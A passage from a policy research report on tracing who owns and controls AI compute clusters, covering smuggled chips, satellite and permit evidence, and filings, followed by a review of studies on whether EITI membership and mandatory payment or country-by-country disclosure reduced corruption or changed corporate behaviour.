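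Google DeepMind has the widest range in absolute terms, even though Google is the best-documented owner. Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and products such as search. Knowing who owns the chips is therefore of limited help in working out who uses them, even when both belong to the same corporate group.

Some computing is hard to assign to one user. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and counting those chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. The researchers left them out, partly because OpenAI may be unable to switch them to research. Assigning chips by whose model they run, rather than by who controls their use, would include them.

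Ownership data can also stay accurate while control changes. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covers all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but ownership data still list the chips under SpaceX.

### Smuggled chips

The Chinese total in the first table covers only official purchases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power.

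The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two alleged schemes. They lowered this number to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might handle, and got about 700,000.

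The weakest input is the share of smuggling that becomes known. The researchers used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two methods also share some cases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The same kind of comparison revealed Cameroon's undeclared gold. The gap suggests that many servers went to China without appearing in Malaysia's export records, but it can't show who bought them.

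### Finding the buildings

Finding a large cluster is easier than identifying its owner. Epoch AI searches satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It confirmed that the site was Amazon's by comparing the buildings there with those at an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

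Permits provide some of the information that the images lack. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the number of generators and the name of the facility's owner. That name may mean little to an outsider, as with "Abilene DC 1, LLC".

The researchers estimate a site's size by counting the fans on its cooling equipment and working out how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the site's power and number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, their estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. In Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building, far too much for its size.

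Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the project's first release, which covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026 coverage had reached an estimated 46%, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI counts 99 sites, most of them still in the United States. Their combined capacity is 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

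The site data and the ownership data are not fully independent. When the researchers don't know which chips a building contains, they infer the type from what its owner was buying at the time. They also estimate xAI's chip holdings from the size of its buildings. If they attributed a site to the wrong company, they might also get the site's computing power wrong, and comparing the two datasets would not necessarily expose the mistake.

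Companies can pay for better information. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells them a data-centre model that also uses satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Investors may therefore know more about a cluster than residents of the town that gave it a tax break. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's free figures to compare countries, and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little information is available.

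### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 projects covers the countries where Epoch AI's site data is thinnest. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, then read the sources themselves and recorded 26 variables for every project. They found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Because they searched for sovereign projects, they may have missed ordinary commercial data centres, which governments have less reason to advertise.

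They sorted the projects by the nationality of the operator:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---:|---:|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

The last row matters most for disclosure. For more than half of these projects, an outsider could find the project but not its operator. Some were only plans and may not have had an operator yet. The gap is smaller for projects with a reported AI use, but the researchers still could not name an operator for 48% of them, or 25% by value.

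The American share is also uncertain because some projects' operators are unidentified. American companies would account for 84% of the value if they ran all of those projects, and 48% if they ran none. Richardson and colleagues used the lower number to estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing capacity: the 54% on American soil, plus 48% of the remaining 46%. The higher number would give about 93%. But the true figure could also be below 76%, because the dataset probably misses many Chinese projects.

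Few projects publish a chip count. Without one, weighting projects by investment value is better than counting projects, which would give a small university machine the same weight as a giant campus. But weighting by investment assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere, even though wages, import costs and bulk discounts vary.

The announcements may also cover different things. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of computing costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. Two identical data centres would get very different weights if one developer announced the full cost and the other only the building. Many projects had no published value.

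### Governments used to own the biggest machines

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which the US government built for science at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had more than 50 times Summit's performance. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 such systems. They found that companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% to about 80% over those six years, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest belonged to systems with mixed ownership, including private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

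The dataset captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so the researchers did not rank individual companies. The overall shift toward private ownership is more reliable, because the dataset probably understates it. Governments tend to publish details of their machines, so the missing systems are more likely to be private.

Abilene, a newer site, now has more compute than all the operational American systems in the 2025 dataset, which totaled 850,000 H100-equivalents. Government backing has not reversed the trend toward company ownership. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote, but companies seem to own most of these projects.

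The shift from public laboratories to companies matters for tracing who owns the largest machines because companies publish less. A public laboratory has little reason to hide who owns its computer.

### What stock-exchange filings add

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish more, and CoreWeave's filings are the best example. Before listing in 2025, it disclosed 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase works out to about 1,472 watts per added chip, which fits Nvidia's H100 generation. Epoch AI used this ratio to estimate CoreWeave's later purchases from its quarterly power figures. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that such a fleet should earn $4.9 billion a year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

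The tech giants reveal less, because AI is only part of their business. They publish their total capital spending but not how much of it goes to AI chips, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The totals can still help show when a press report is doubtful. Oracle's reported $40 billion chip bill at Abilene is about twice what the chips should cost, and more than the roughly $35 billion of Oracle's entire capital spending in the year to November 2025. The $40 billion may include a later expansion or other equipment.

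Companies can also leave names out of their filings. Nvidia said in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so the company is very likely OpenAI, but Nvidia gave neither the name nor the amount.

### Where the trail stops

An outsider with all these sources can usually connect a very large American site to a corporate group and estimate the site's size. Identifying the people who own the group requires other records. American law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake, which helps identify the owners of Meta or Oracle. The rule does not cover investors in a private fund that owns part of a data-centre joint venture, and none of the datasets is designed to list them.

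Control by contract is even harder to see from outside. Satellite images can show that a building is running, but not who has the right to shut it down. The leases and joint-venture agreements that determine this are mostly private. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that even with a perfect analysis of a site, they may not know who uses it or how much of it they use, because cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret.

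A cluster's user can also change before the data is updated. The ownership and usage tables above describe the end of 2025, before Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also tries to count chips from open sources, concludes that the US government cannot learn how China uses computing without something like a know-your-customer check, which requires the seller to establish who its customer is and who is behind that customer. Cloud companies already know whom they bill, but that customer may be a front.

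## Country comparisons of corruption before and after joining the EITI

No ownership or payment rule for AI clusters has existed long enough for researchers to measure its effects, so evidence on whether such rules work has to come from oil, gas and mining. The EITI has covered those industries for more than two decades, and the obvious test is whether corruption fell in the countries that joined.

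Few studies have rigorously tested whether corruption changes after a country joins the EITI. Rathinam, Finetti and colleagues (2019) mapped the evidence in *The effect of transparency and accountability interventions in the extractive sectors* for 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes. They went through 3,821 records on low- and middle-income countries and kept 20 studies. Nine of these evaluated the EITI. Two others were systematic reviews of research on it, but they had low confidence in both because of major weaknesses in the reviews' methods.

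None of the nine evaluations was an experiment, because countries choose whether to join. A government that joins may already be planning to fight corruption, in which case corruption might have fallen anyway. Another may join because its reputation is bad and it wants aid. An early comparison by Ölcer found that surveys rated EITI members as more corrupt than other countries in 2007, but this probably reflects which countries chose to join more than any effect of joining.

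Corruption is also hard to measure because bribes leave few records. Researchers mostly use indexes of how corrupt a country seems to the people surveyed. The two best known are Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index and the World Bank's Control of Corruption index. They are better at ranking countries in a given year than at tracking one country over time. The World Bank's scale changes every year, and Transparency International changed its method in 2012, so its earlier and later scores are not comparable. Both indexes cover the whole public sector, including police and courts that have nothing to do with mining.

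If an EITI report exposes a scandal, people may conclude that corruption has got worse even if it has fallen. They may also think better of an honest government once it publishes figures that disprove rumours, which Zambian officials gave as a reason for joining.

### Making non-members resemble members

A common way to deal with self-selection is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change among members with the change among non-members. If members' corruption scores fell by 10 points and non-members' by 6, the estimated effect would be a 4-point fall. This estimate is right only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the EITI, which is doubtful if the groups were very different to begin with.

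Fenton Villar (2021), in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, dealt with this by reweighting the non-members, a technique called *entropy balancing*. For example, if members have an average income of $2,000 per person and two non-members have incomes of $1,000 and $5,000, giving the poorer one three-quarters of the weight brings the non-members' average to $2,000 too. Fenton Villar balanced ten characteristics at once, including income, aid, press freedom and earlier corruption.

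The study covered 78 developing countries from 2002 to 2016. Of these, 33 had committed to the EITI and 21 had gone on to pass its assessment and become "compliant", as the EITI then called it. Fenton Villar measured corruption with the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which combines 110 questions from 17 surveys and keeps the same scale from year to year. The table shows how much more members improved than non-members, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely countries' scores were spread in 2002:

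| Members | Ordinary comparison | After reweighting |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 33 committed countries | 0.025, not significant | 0.347, significant |
| The 21 compliant countries | 0.128, not significant | 0.391, significant |

An improvement of 0.347 means that about 64% of members would do better than the average comparison country, compared with 50% if the EITI had no effect. The improvement is moderate, but it appears only after the reweighting.

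A test on earlier data favors the reweighted figures. Fenton Villar ran the same comparison for 1997 to 2002, before the EITI existed, when there should have been no difference between the groups. The ordinary method showed a small but significant difference, and the reweighted method did not. However, this test covered five years and the main comparison covers 14, so the groups could still have diverged for other reasons.

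Reweighting also can't adjust for factors nobody has measured. Fenton Villar calculated that such a factor would have to make countries about two and a half times as likely to join before it could overturn the result. The election of a reforming government might well make a country that much more likely to join, and such a government would probably fight corruption in other ways too.

The slightly larger improvement among compliant countries is weak evidence that better implementation helps. These countries were poorer and more dependent on aid than the average member, and perhaps had more to gain. Fenton Villar tried to balance them against the 12 members that had not reached compliance, but could not find weights that did so. Years of membership made no significant difference, although some governments had joined early and made little progress.

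### Building an artificial Zambia

Averages can hide a success in one country and a failure in another. To study one country at a time, researchers use the *synthetic control method*, which compares the country with a weighted average of several non-members. They choose the weights so that the average's corruption scores closely follow the country's scores before it joins. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect of joining. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeat the analysis for countries that never joined. If 2 out of 40 non-members show a gap at least as large, the estimated probability of such a gap arising by chance is 5%.

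Fenton Villar and Papyrakis (2017), in *Evaluating the impact of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) on corruption in Zambia*, used this method, with 2002–06 as the period before the EITI. Zambia asked the World Bank to study the costs and benefits of joining in 2007, committed in 2008 and became a candidate in 2009. On the World Bank's index, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5, Zambia gained 0.20 points relative to its artificial counterpart in 2007 and another 0.12 in 2008. After that the gap hardly changed.

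Transparency International's index also showed the clearest improvement in these two years. But over the whole period, the improvement on that index was significant on only one of the researchers' three tests, and the improvement on the World Bank's index was significant on none. The tests differ in how they treat non-members whose artificial versions fit badly.

Zambia's scores improved before it became an EITI candidate and had to publish reports, so the improvement can't have come from people reading those reports. Fenton Villar and Papyrakis suggest that the government's early steps signalled less tolerance of corruption, and that corrupt officials held back for fear of exposure. Alternatively, the announcement may have improved Zambia's reputation without changing what officials did, and perception indexes can't distinguish between these explanations.

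### Five Latin American countries

López-Cazar, Papyrakis and Pellegrini (2020), in *The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and corruption in Latin America*, used the same method for the first five countries to join in the region, with data up to 2017. Besides the World Bank's index, they used two indexes from Varieties of Democracy, an academic dataset: one for corruption among holders of political office and one for corruption among public employees. The table shows how each country compared with its artificial counterpart after committing to the EITI, counting only differences significant at the 10% level or better:

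| Country and year of commitment | World Bank index | Political office-holders | Public employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2013 | No difference | No difference | More corruption |
| Guatemala, 2010 | No difference | More corruption | No difference |
| Honduras, 2012 | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Peru, 2005 | No difference | More at first, less in later years | No difference |
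| Trinidad and Tobago, 2010 | More corruption | More at first, less in later years | More at first, then less |

López-Cazar and colleagues conclude that joining did not substantially reduce corruption in any of the five countries. They made 42 estimates, one for each combination of country, index and stage of membership. Fifteen were statistically significant at the 10% level, compared with about four expected by chance, and 11 of the 15 showed more corruption. This is weak evidence that the EITI did harm, because the three indexes overlap so much that a single bad period can count several times, nine of the 15 estimates come from Trinidad and Tobago, and most of the differences were small.

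Events outside the EITI may explain some of the changes. In Peru, the higher readings coincided with the release of recordings about bribes for oil exploration rights. The later fall coincided with investigations of Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that had bribed Peruvian officials, and with the jailing of some of those involved. The EITI's reports on Peru did not highlight cases of corruption.

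Joining the EITI also did not guarantee full disclosure. When Trinidad and Tobago tried to extend reporting to ten mining companies in 2016, only four returned the forms, and the country's finance ministry was reluctant to release financial information. Comparisons of members with non-members therefore partly compare countries by whether they promised to publish, regardless of how much they published.

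### Studies that found no improvement

Several widely cited studies found no effect on corruption. Sovacool and colleagues (2016) compared how World Bank scores changed from 2002 to 2014 in countries that had joined the EITI by 2014 and in countries that had not, and found no significant difference. Fenton Villar objects that this design may understate an effect that grows with time. For example, if early joiners improved by 10 points and an equal number of recent joiners had not yet changed, the average improvement would be only 5 points.

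Öge (2016) mainly compared countries with their own earlier trends. López-Cazar and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that Öge found the EITI increased transparency but had no significant effect on corruption. We would expect this result if governments published the data and nobody acted on it, or if the corruption indexes were too crude to pick up an improvement in a single industry.

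Corrigan (2014) found that corruption fell as soon as countries committed to the EITI. Corrigan's 2017 study adjusted for permanent differences between countries and found no significant effect on corruption, though it found a benefit for economic development. Kasekende and colleagues (2016) modelled countries' decision to join along with its consequences, and found a small increase in corruption.

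The choice of index explains some of this disagreement. Fenton Villar reports that the main indexes rank countries similarly, with correlations above 0.9 between countries' average scores. For changes within a country, the correlation between the Bayesian indicator and the others is below 0.5. Researchers using different indexes can therefore disagree about whether Zambia has improved, even if they agree that it is more corrupt than Botswana.

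*Transparently corrupt*, a conference paper on low-income countries, also uses an index that is comparable over time, but it reports no fall in perceived corruption after countries joined, and some evidence of an increase in poor autocracies. Results also depend on the choice of comparison countries and the date from which a country counts as a member. Etter and López-Cazar et al. both compared Peru with an artificial Peru built from other countries' data. Etter found that corruption fell after Peru joined, while López-Cazar et al. found no lasting reduction.

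Fenton Villar's study is the best evidence for an improvement, because it deals with both self-selection and the changing scales of the indexes. But its main result depends on how it weights 45 non-members, and other studies with reasonable methods get different results. A large, general fall in corruption would probably have shown up in more of the studies, though they could easily have missed a modest one.

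### The German study of 2026

The most recent evaluation, *Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process* (BMZ, 2026), is more favourable to the EITI but uses a weaker method. Germany's development agency, GIZ, commissioned it with funding from the development ministry, BMZ. It compares each member country's years in the EITI with its years outside, using a separate regression for each country. The data run from 2000 to 2023 and average about 15 yearly observations per country.

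After joining the EITI, 17 of 57 countries show a statistically significant improvement in corruption, and two show a significant deterioration. For foreign investment, six of 55 countries show a significant improvement and two a significant deterioration. The researchers conclude that the EITI can help with both, especially where a government implements it well.

These results can't show that the EITI caused the changes, because the regressions include no countries outside the EITI for comparison. Guyana, for example, has one of the strongest investment results. It joined in 2017, two years after ExxonMobil found large oil reserves off its coast, and the oil would have attracted foreign money anyway. The researchers acknowledge that commodity prices and other reforms may explain such changes. They also use Transparency International's corruption index from both before and after its method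 changed in 2012. Because of that change, Fenton Villar and Papyrakis used the index only up to 2011.

Some of the estimates are implausible. The investment coefficient for Iraq is 27.45. Because the researchers used the logarithm of investment, this would mean that investment grew by a factor of more than 800 billion. The result is not statistically significant and the researchers do not rely on it, but it shows how unreliable a regression can be with so little data.

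The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is one of the study's two detailed cases, and the findings on it conflict. Its investment coefficient is 1.44 and highly significant, which implies that yearly inflows were about four times as high during membership, after adjusting for the other indicators. The researchers call this a "robust and positive association". Yet they also write that reforms in the DRC "have not yet translated into statistically significant governance or FDI [foreign direct investment] gains", and a later chapter also describes the investment changes as not significant. The study does not explain the discrepancy, so its results are not a safe basis for saying that transparency brought investors to the DRC.

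The other case, Zambia, has a similar problem. The table of results shows a large and highly significant improvement in corruption (a coefficient of 8.31), but the chapter on Zambia reports no significant reduction. The table is also inconsistent with the claim that better implementation brings larger gains. Guyana, whose implementation the study rates "fairly low", has one of the strongest results, while the DRC and Armenia, both rated "high", have negative coefficients that are not significant.

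The interviews are more informative about how the EITI works, but the researchers spoke to only 20 people, including four in Zambia and two in the DRC. At least five of the 20 worked for the EITI or its national offices. None of the mining companies interviewed named EITI membership as a direct factor in its investment decisions. The companies cared more about geology, taxes, security and infrastructure.

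One interviewee in the DRC described a case, undetectable in the regressions, in which disclosure led to a correction as intended. The national EITI office reported that Gécamines, the state mining company, had received advance payments from its partners. The Court of Accounts then audited the payments, and they now have to pass through the finance ministry. The evidence is largely the account of someone involved in the EITI, but auditors' reports and payment records could confirm it, which no national corruption index could do.

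### What a membership comparison can't test

All these studies measure the effect of joining the EITI as a whole, so even a convincing fall in corruption would not show which part of the scheme caused it. Company-level studies of payment reports can at least examine one rule at a time.

Most of the research is also too old to test the ownership and contract rules, which became mandatory only in 2020 and 2021. Fenton Villar's data end in 2016, and the data for the five Latin American countries end in 2017. Zambia first required companies to disclose their beneficial owners when it changed its company law in 2017, ten years after its corruption scores began to improve. The German study's data reach 2023, but the study does not separate the years before the ownership rule from the years after it.

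These comparisons also did not measure whether anyone learned who controlled a mine or an oil field. A researcher could test that directly by checking, for a sample of licences, how often an outsider could name the real owner before and after disclosure. Outsiders might be able to name more owners even in a country where corruption did not fall, for example because prosecutors ignored the information. According to the EITI, Armenian regulators rejected an application for a mining licence after checking it against their ownership register, but one rejection would hardly change a national corruption index.

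A country can also score well on the EITI while the owners of its companies remain hidden. The DRC scored 85.5 out of 100 in its 2022 assessment and has published 327 contract documents. But according to BMZ, the beneficial owners of many companies in those deals are still unclear or the reports are inconsistent.

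## Company-level studies of payment disclosure

Payment laws are easier to evaluate than EITI membership because they bind only some of the companies working in a country. Suppose a Norwegian and an American company both pump oil in Ghana, and only the Norwegian one has to publish its payments. A new government in Ghana or a fall in the oil price would affect both, so neither event can easily explain a difference between them that appears after the Norwegian company starts reporting.

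*The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment* (Rauter, 2020) used this kind of comparison to study the European and Canadian laws. Companies paid host governments more once they had to disclose these payments. They also invested less, and competitors not subject to the laws took over some of their business.

### One rule with several starting dates

Norwegian companies had to report on financial years starting from January 2014, British and French ones from January 2015, and Canadian ones from June 2015. Most other European countries followed in January 2016, and Ireland in 2017. Rauter collected reports from 308 companies in 15 countries and compared these companies with others based and listed elsewhere. The staggered start makes a coincidence less likely, because any other explanation for the change has to fit several start dates instead of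 one.

The companies' own reports start when the laws took effect, so they don't show earlier payments. Rauter instead used EITI reports from 13 host countries, including Ghana, Iraq and Zambia, for 2010 to 2016. These give each company's total payment to a country in each year, so anyone could look up those totals before the new laws. The laws added a breakdown by project and type of payment, and a single report covering every country where the company worked. The study therefore measures the effect of improving existing disclosure, and a company whose payments had been entirely secret might react more strongly.

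### Higher payments and lower investment

The results compare companies that had to report with companies that did not:

| Outcome | Data | Change for disclosing companies, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to host governments | EITI reports from 13 countries | Up about 12% |
| New investment in host countries | Listed companies' accounts | Down 28% |
| Bids for oil and gas blocks | 36 auctions in eight African countries | 10 percentage points less likely to bid |
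| New licences | 1,250 licences in 28 African countries | 0.8 percentage points less likely to win one in a given country and year |

The 12% is only approximately a percentage change, because Rauter adds one to the payment measure before taking its logarithm. The increase also appears without logarithms. The 12% is also relative to the change in the American company's payments. The estimate would be about the same if the Norwegian company's payments rose by 12% while the American's stayed level, or if the Norwegian's rose by 6% while the American's fell by 6%.

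This matters more for investment. Suppose two companies each invest $100 million a year, and a $10 million project moves from the company that discloses its payments to the one that doesn't. The disclosing company now invests $90 million and the other $110 million, a gap of $20 million even though only $10 million moved. Rauter found that non-disclosing companies did increase their investment as disclosing ones cut theirs. The 28% therefore probably overstates the cut, and it doesn't measure how much investment the host countries lost.

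Governments might also have chosen their starting dates for reasons related to investment. To check this, Rauter compared companies within the same home country. Some had to report a few months later than others because their financial years ended later, and small unlisted ones never had to. Investment still fell among the companies that had started reporting.

The evidence on licences is weaker, because the bidding result comes from only 31 companies and the fall in licences won is significant only at the 10% level. The fall was about 12 percentage points, but this figure covers only countries where a company held a licence at some point in the study. The total number of bids did not fall, which suggests that other companies replaced those that stayed away.

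Before the laws, the companies that would later have to report got more oil or gas from each well than their competitors. Rauter looked at 119 blocks in Angola, Ghana, Nigeria and Tunisia where licences changed hands. After 2013, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points where a share of the licence passed to a non-disclosing company, compared with blocks where it passed to a disclosing one. Total production fell by a similar amount.

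The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Rauter calculated the size by multiplying a coefficient of −0.096 by 36%, the average share that changed hands. But the regression uses the logarithm of the share, so the coefficient describes proportional changes in the share, not percentage-point changes. Doubling the share would go with about 6% less output per well.

Rauter attributes the lost output to the uneven application of the rule rather than to disclosure itself. This is plausible, but the study contains no case in which every competitor had to report. It also follows companies for five years at most, so it cannot show whether the 12% increase in payments from existing projects makes up for the royalties that projects abandoned in 2016 might have generated over decades.

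### Reputation or fewer bribes

Rauter's explanation is that companies feared for their reputations. If the public can see that a company pays a poor country very little, customers may boycott it, investors may demand a higher return and employees may want more pay. Three tests support this explanation.

Rauter first tested whether the effects were larger for companies at greater risk of public shaming. To measure that risk, Rauter listed the companies that nine activist groups had targeted since 2000 and counted how often business newspapers had mentioned each company. Payments rose more, and investment fell more, among companies that activists had already targeted and among the quarter of companies with the most press coverage.

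The second comparison was between host countries. A low payment looks worse in a country whose officials are easy to bribe, and payments rose by roughly 32% in the most corrupt countries and 9% elsewhere. The third comparison was between types of payment. Officials have some discretion over royalties, licence fees and bonuses, while tax law sets corporate income tax. The increase was larger among companies for which these discretionary payments made up a sizeable share of the total.

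Three of the seven differences that Rauter reports in these tests are significant only at the 10% level. A fall in bribery could also explain the results on corrupt countries and discretionary payments. If officials used to accept low royalties in return for bribes, and reporting made this too risky, payments would rise most in these cases. Rauter acknowledges that the data don't record bribes, so the study can't distinguish companies that stopped paying them from honest companies that wanted to look more generous. The shaming test is better evidence that companies were protecting their reputations, although companies with a lot of press coverage are probably also large and have more to lose from a prosecution.

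### What investors expected

Other studies measured how share prices reacted to news about the payment laws. In an *event study*, researchers estimate how a share's price would normally have moved over a few days, given how the rest of the market moved, and treat any remaining movement as the effect of the news.

*The power of financial transparency* (Johannesen and Larsen, 2016) covers the European directives. *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* (Healy and Serafeim) covers the American law of 2010, and *Financial Disclosure Regulation to Achieve Public Policy Objectives* (Hombach and Sellhorn, 2017) covers the long dispute over how the SEC would apply that law.

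| Study | News | Average fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Johannesen and Larsen | The European Parliament's endorsement in 2011 and a legislative compromise in 2013 | 2.3–6.0% on each occasion |
| Healy and Serafeim | The proposal and passage of Section 1504 | 0.9–1.1% |
| Hombach and Sellhorn | Twelve events in the making of the SEC's rule, 2010–15 | 1.17% per event |

The European estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. Shares fell by 4.6–6.0% on each occasion relative to the world stock market, but by only 2.3–2.5% relative to oil and mining companies listed outside Europe. The smaller figures are probably safer, because a drop in commodity prices during the same four days would affect both groups of companies. Johannesen and Larsen suggest that these figures may be too small, since investors may have expected other countries to copy the European rule. Share prices hardly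 moved when the Parliament and the Council formally adopted the law later in 2013, perhaps because investors already expected it.

Some of the twelve events Hombach and Sellhorn studied made a strict American rule more likely, while others, such as the July 2013 court decision that struck the rule down, made it less likely. This mix gives some protection against coincidence, because a general slump in oil shares would not produce opposite reactions to the two kinds of news.

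A fall in share price shows that investors expected the law to cost shareholders money, but not why. Johannesen and Larsen point out that preparing the reports would cost about $0.3 million per company, far too little to explain the losses, and conclude that investors expected the law to reduce tax evasion. They also allow that companies might lose by revealing sensitive information to competitors. Healy and Serafeim found larger falls, of 2.4–3.8%, among companies working in countries that banned such disclosure or might seize their assets. Investors may have feared that these companies would face conflicting laws, or that host governments would use the figures to demand better terms.

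Public pressure also seems to have been part of the expected cost. Hombach and Sellhorn report that share prices fell further for the companies that already faced the most criticism from the media and campaigners. The same was true among 35 companies that had oil and gas only in the United States and so had no foreign government to fear, though with so few companies the result is significant only at the 10% level.

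A loss to shareholders may be a gain to someone else. If a mining company that used to pay a $20 million royalty starts paying the $30 million it owes, its owners lose $10 million and the treasury gains that amount. A company that loses a good project to an unregulated competitor also loses value, but the treasury may gain nothing. Investors can also misjudge what a law will do, and those who sold shares in 2010 were reacting to a duty that the SEC took more than ten years to settle.

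### How often companies disclosed voluntarily

Before the laws, hardly any oil company published its payments by choice. Healy and Serafeim used Transparency International data for 2006 and 2009 on 31 large producers in 66 host countries. Across 461 combinations of company, host country and year, companies disclosed no payments in 93%, some types of payment in 2.7% and all types in 4.3%. Norway's Statoil was the main exception, with full disclosure in 71% of its combinations. It had begun to publish more after a corruption case over its business in Iran.

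Only four companies increased their disclosure between the two years, across 11 host countries. Three of them did so after media allegations of corruption or other wrongdoing in those countries. These cases are very few, but they fit the other evidence that companies gained little from disclosure unless they already faced a scandal.

Companies that publicly supported transparency did not always disclose their payments in full either. When the EITI tightened its expectations of companies, 33% of them were not publishing complete project-level payments, according to Oxfam America. These included ExxonMobil and Chevron, which both had representatives on the EITI's board.

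### Reporting to the public or to the tax office

Confidential disclosure can also change how much tax companies pay. Since 2016, multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million have had to give European tax authorities a confidential breakdown of their revenue, profits, tax and employees in each country. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, compared groups above and below this threshold. The reports raised effective tax rates, the share of profit that goes in tax, by 1–2 percentage points, or €10–20 million a year for a group with €1 billion of annual profit. Joshi found only a limited effect on profit shifting to low-tax countries, which began in 2018.

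Some groups seem to have changed their operations to fit their tax arrangements. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2021) found that groups above the threshold expanded in six European countries with favourable tax regimes, including Ireland and Luxembourg. Their tangible assets there, as a share of total assets, rose by about two percentage points more than those of groups below the threshold. A tax inspector will be suspicious of large profits in a country where a group has no staff or buildings, and adding staff or buildings is one way to make the profits look genuine. The groups also closed subsidiaries, especially in tax havens. The companies with the most to lose from bad publicity did not account for these results, as one would expect when only the tax office can read the reports.

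In a more recent American study, *The Effect of U.S. Country-by-Country Reporting*, Nessa, Persson and colleagues (2025) used confidential tax records from 2011 to 2018 and, contrary to the European findings, found no change in profit shifting or in where companies did business. Both sets of findings may be right, because the American tax authority already received much of the same information in other forms, while European authorities had known much less about what companies did abroad. De Simone and Olbert also acknowledge that other campaigns against tax avoidance in the same years may have inflated their estimates.

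The European Union decided to make country-by-country reports public. Because tax authorities already had the figures, researchers can study the effect of publicity alone. Müller (2024), in *How do investors value the publication of tax information*, used this to estimate the expected cost to companies and found that share prices fell around the announcement. Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, examined what listed companies did from the announcement in 2021 to 2023, before the first reports were due.

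Across all industries, Soffe and Incerti found no effect. But effective tax rates rose by 5–8 percentage points among large energy, utility and property companies, mainly those that report environmental and social scores, which the researchers took as a sign of concern for reputation. Both the energy and utility sector and the property sector had been under heavy media scrutiny. The pattern resembles Rauter's, but it is weaker evidence, because testing industries separately when there is no overall effect makes a chance finding more likely. Several European governments imposed windfall taxes on energy companies in 2022, which could explain some of the rise in that sector, though not in property.

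Together, the studies suggest that a report's effect depends as much on who reads it as on what it contains. Confidential reports changed companies' behaviour where a capable authority learned something new from them, while public reports did so mainly where campaigners or journalists could embarrass companies over low payments.

### Business moves outside the rule

The displacement Rauter found could occur in any sector where companies outside a rule can do the same work as those inside it. Rauter quotes a February 2020 letter in which the French oil company Total complained of a "competitive disadvantage detrimental to EU issuers" and urged the SEC to adopt equally strict requirements.

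Tang, Elfenbein and Pasipanodya (2025) report in *Self-regulation, corruption, and competitiveness in extractive industries* that companies that endorsed the EITI early became less successful at winning licences in highly corrupt countries. These companies then lobbied for mandatory reporting and gained a lasting advantage once it took effect.

This result could be consistent with Rauter's finding that companies lost ground after the laws began, because the two studies make different comparisons. Rauter compared companies covered by the laws with companies that weren't, while Tang and colleagues followed the early supporters of the EITI. A European supporter could gain ground on a European competitor that had never disclosed its payments before, even if both lost licences to a company that still didn't have to report.

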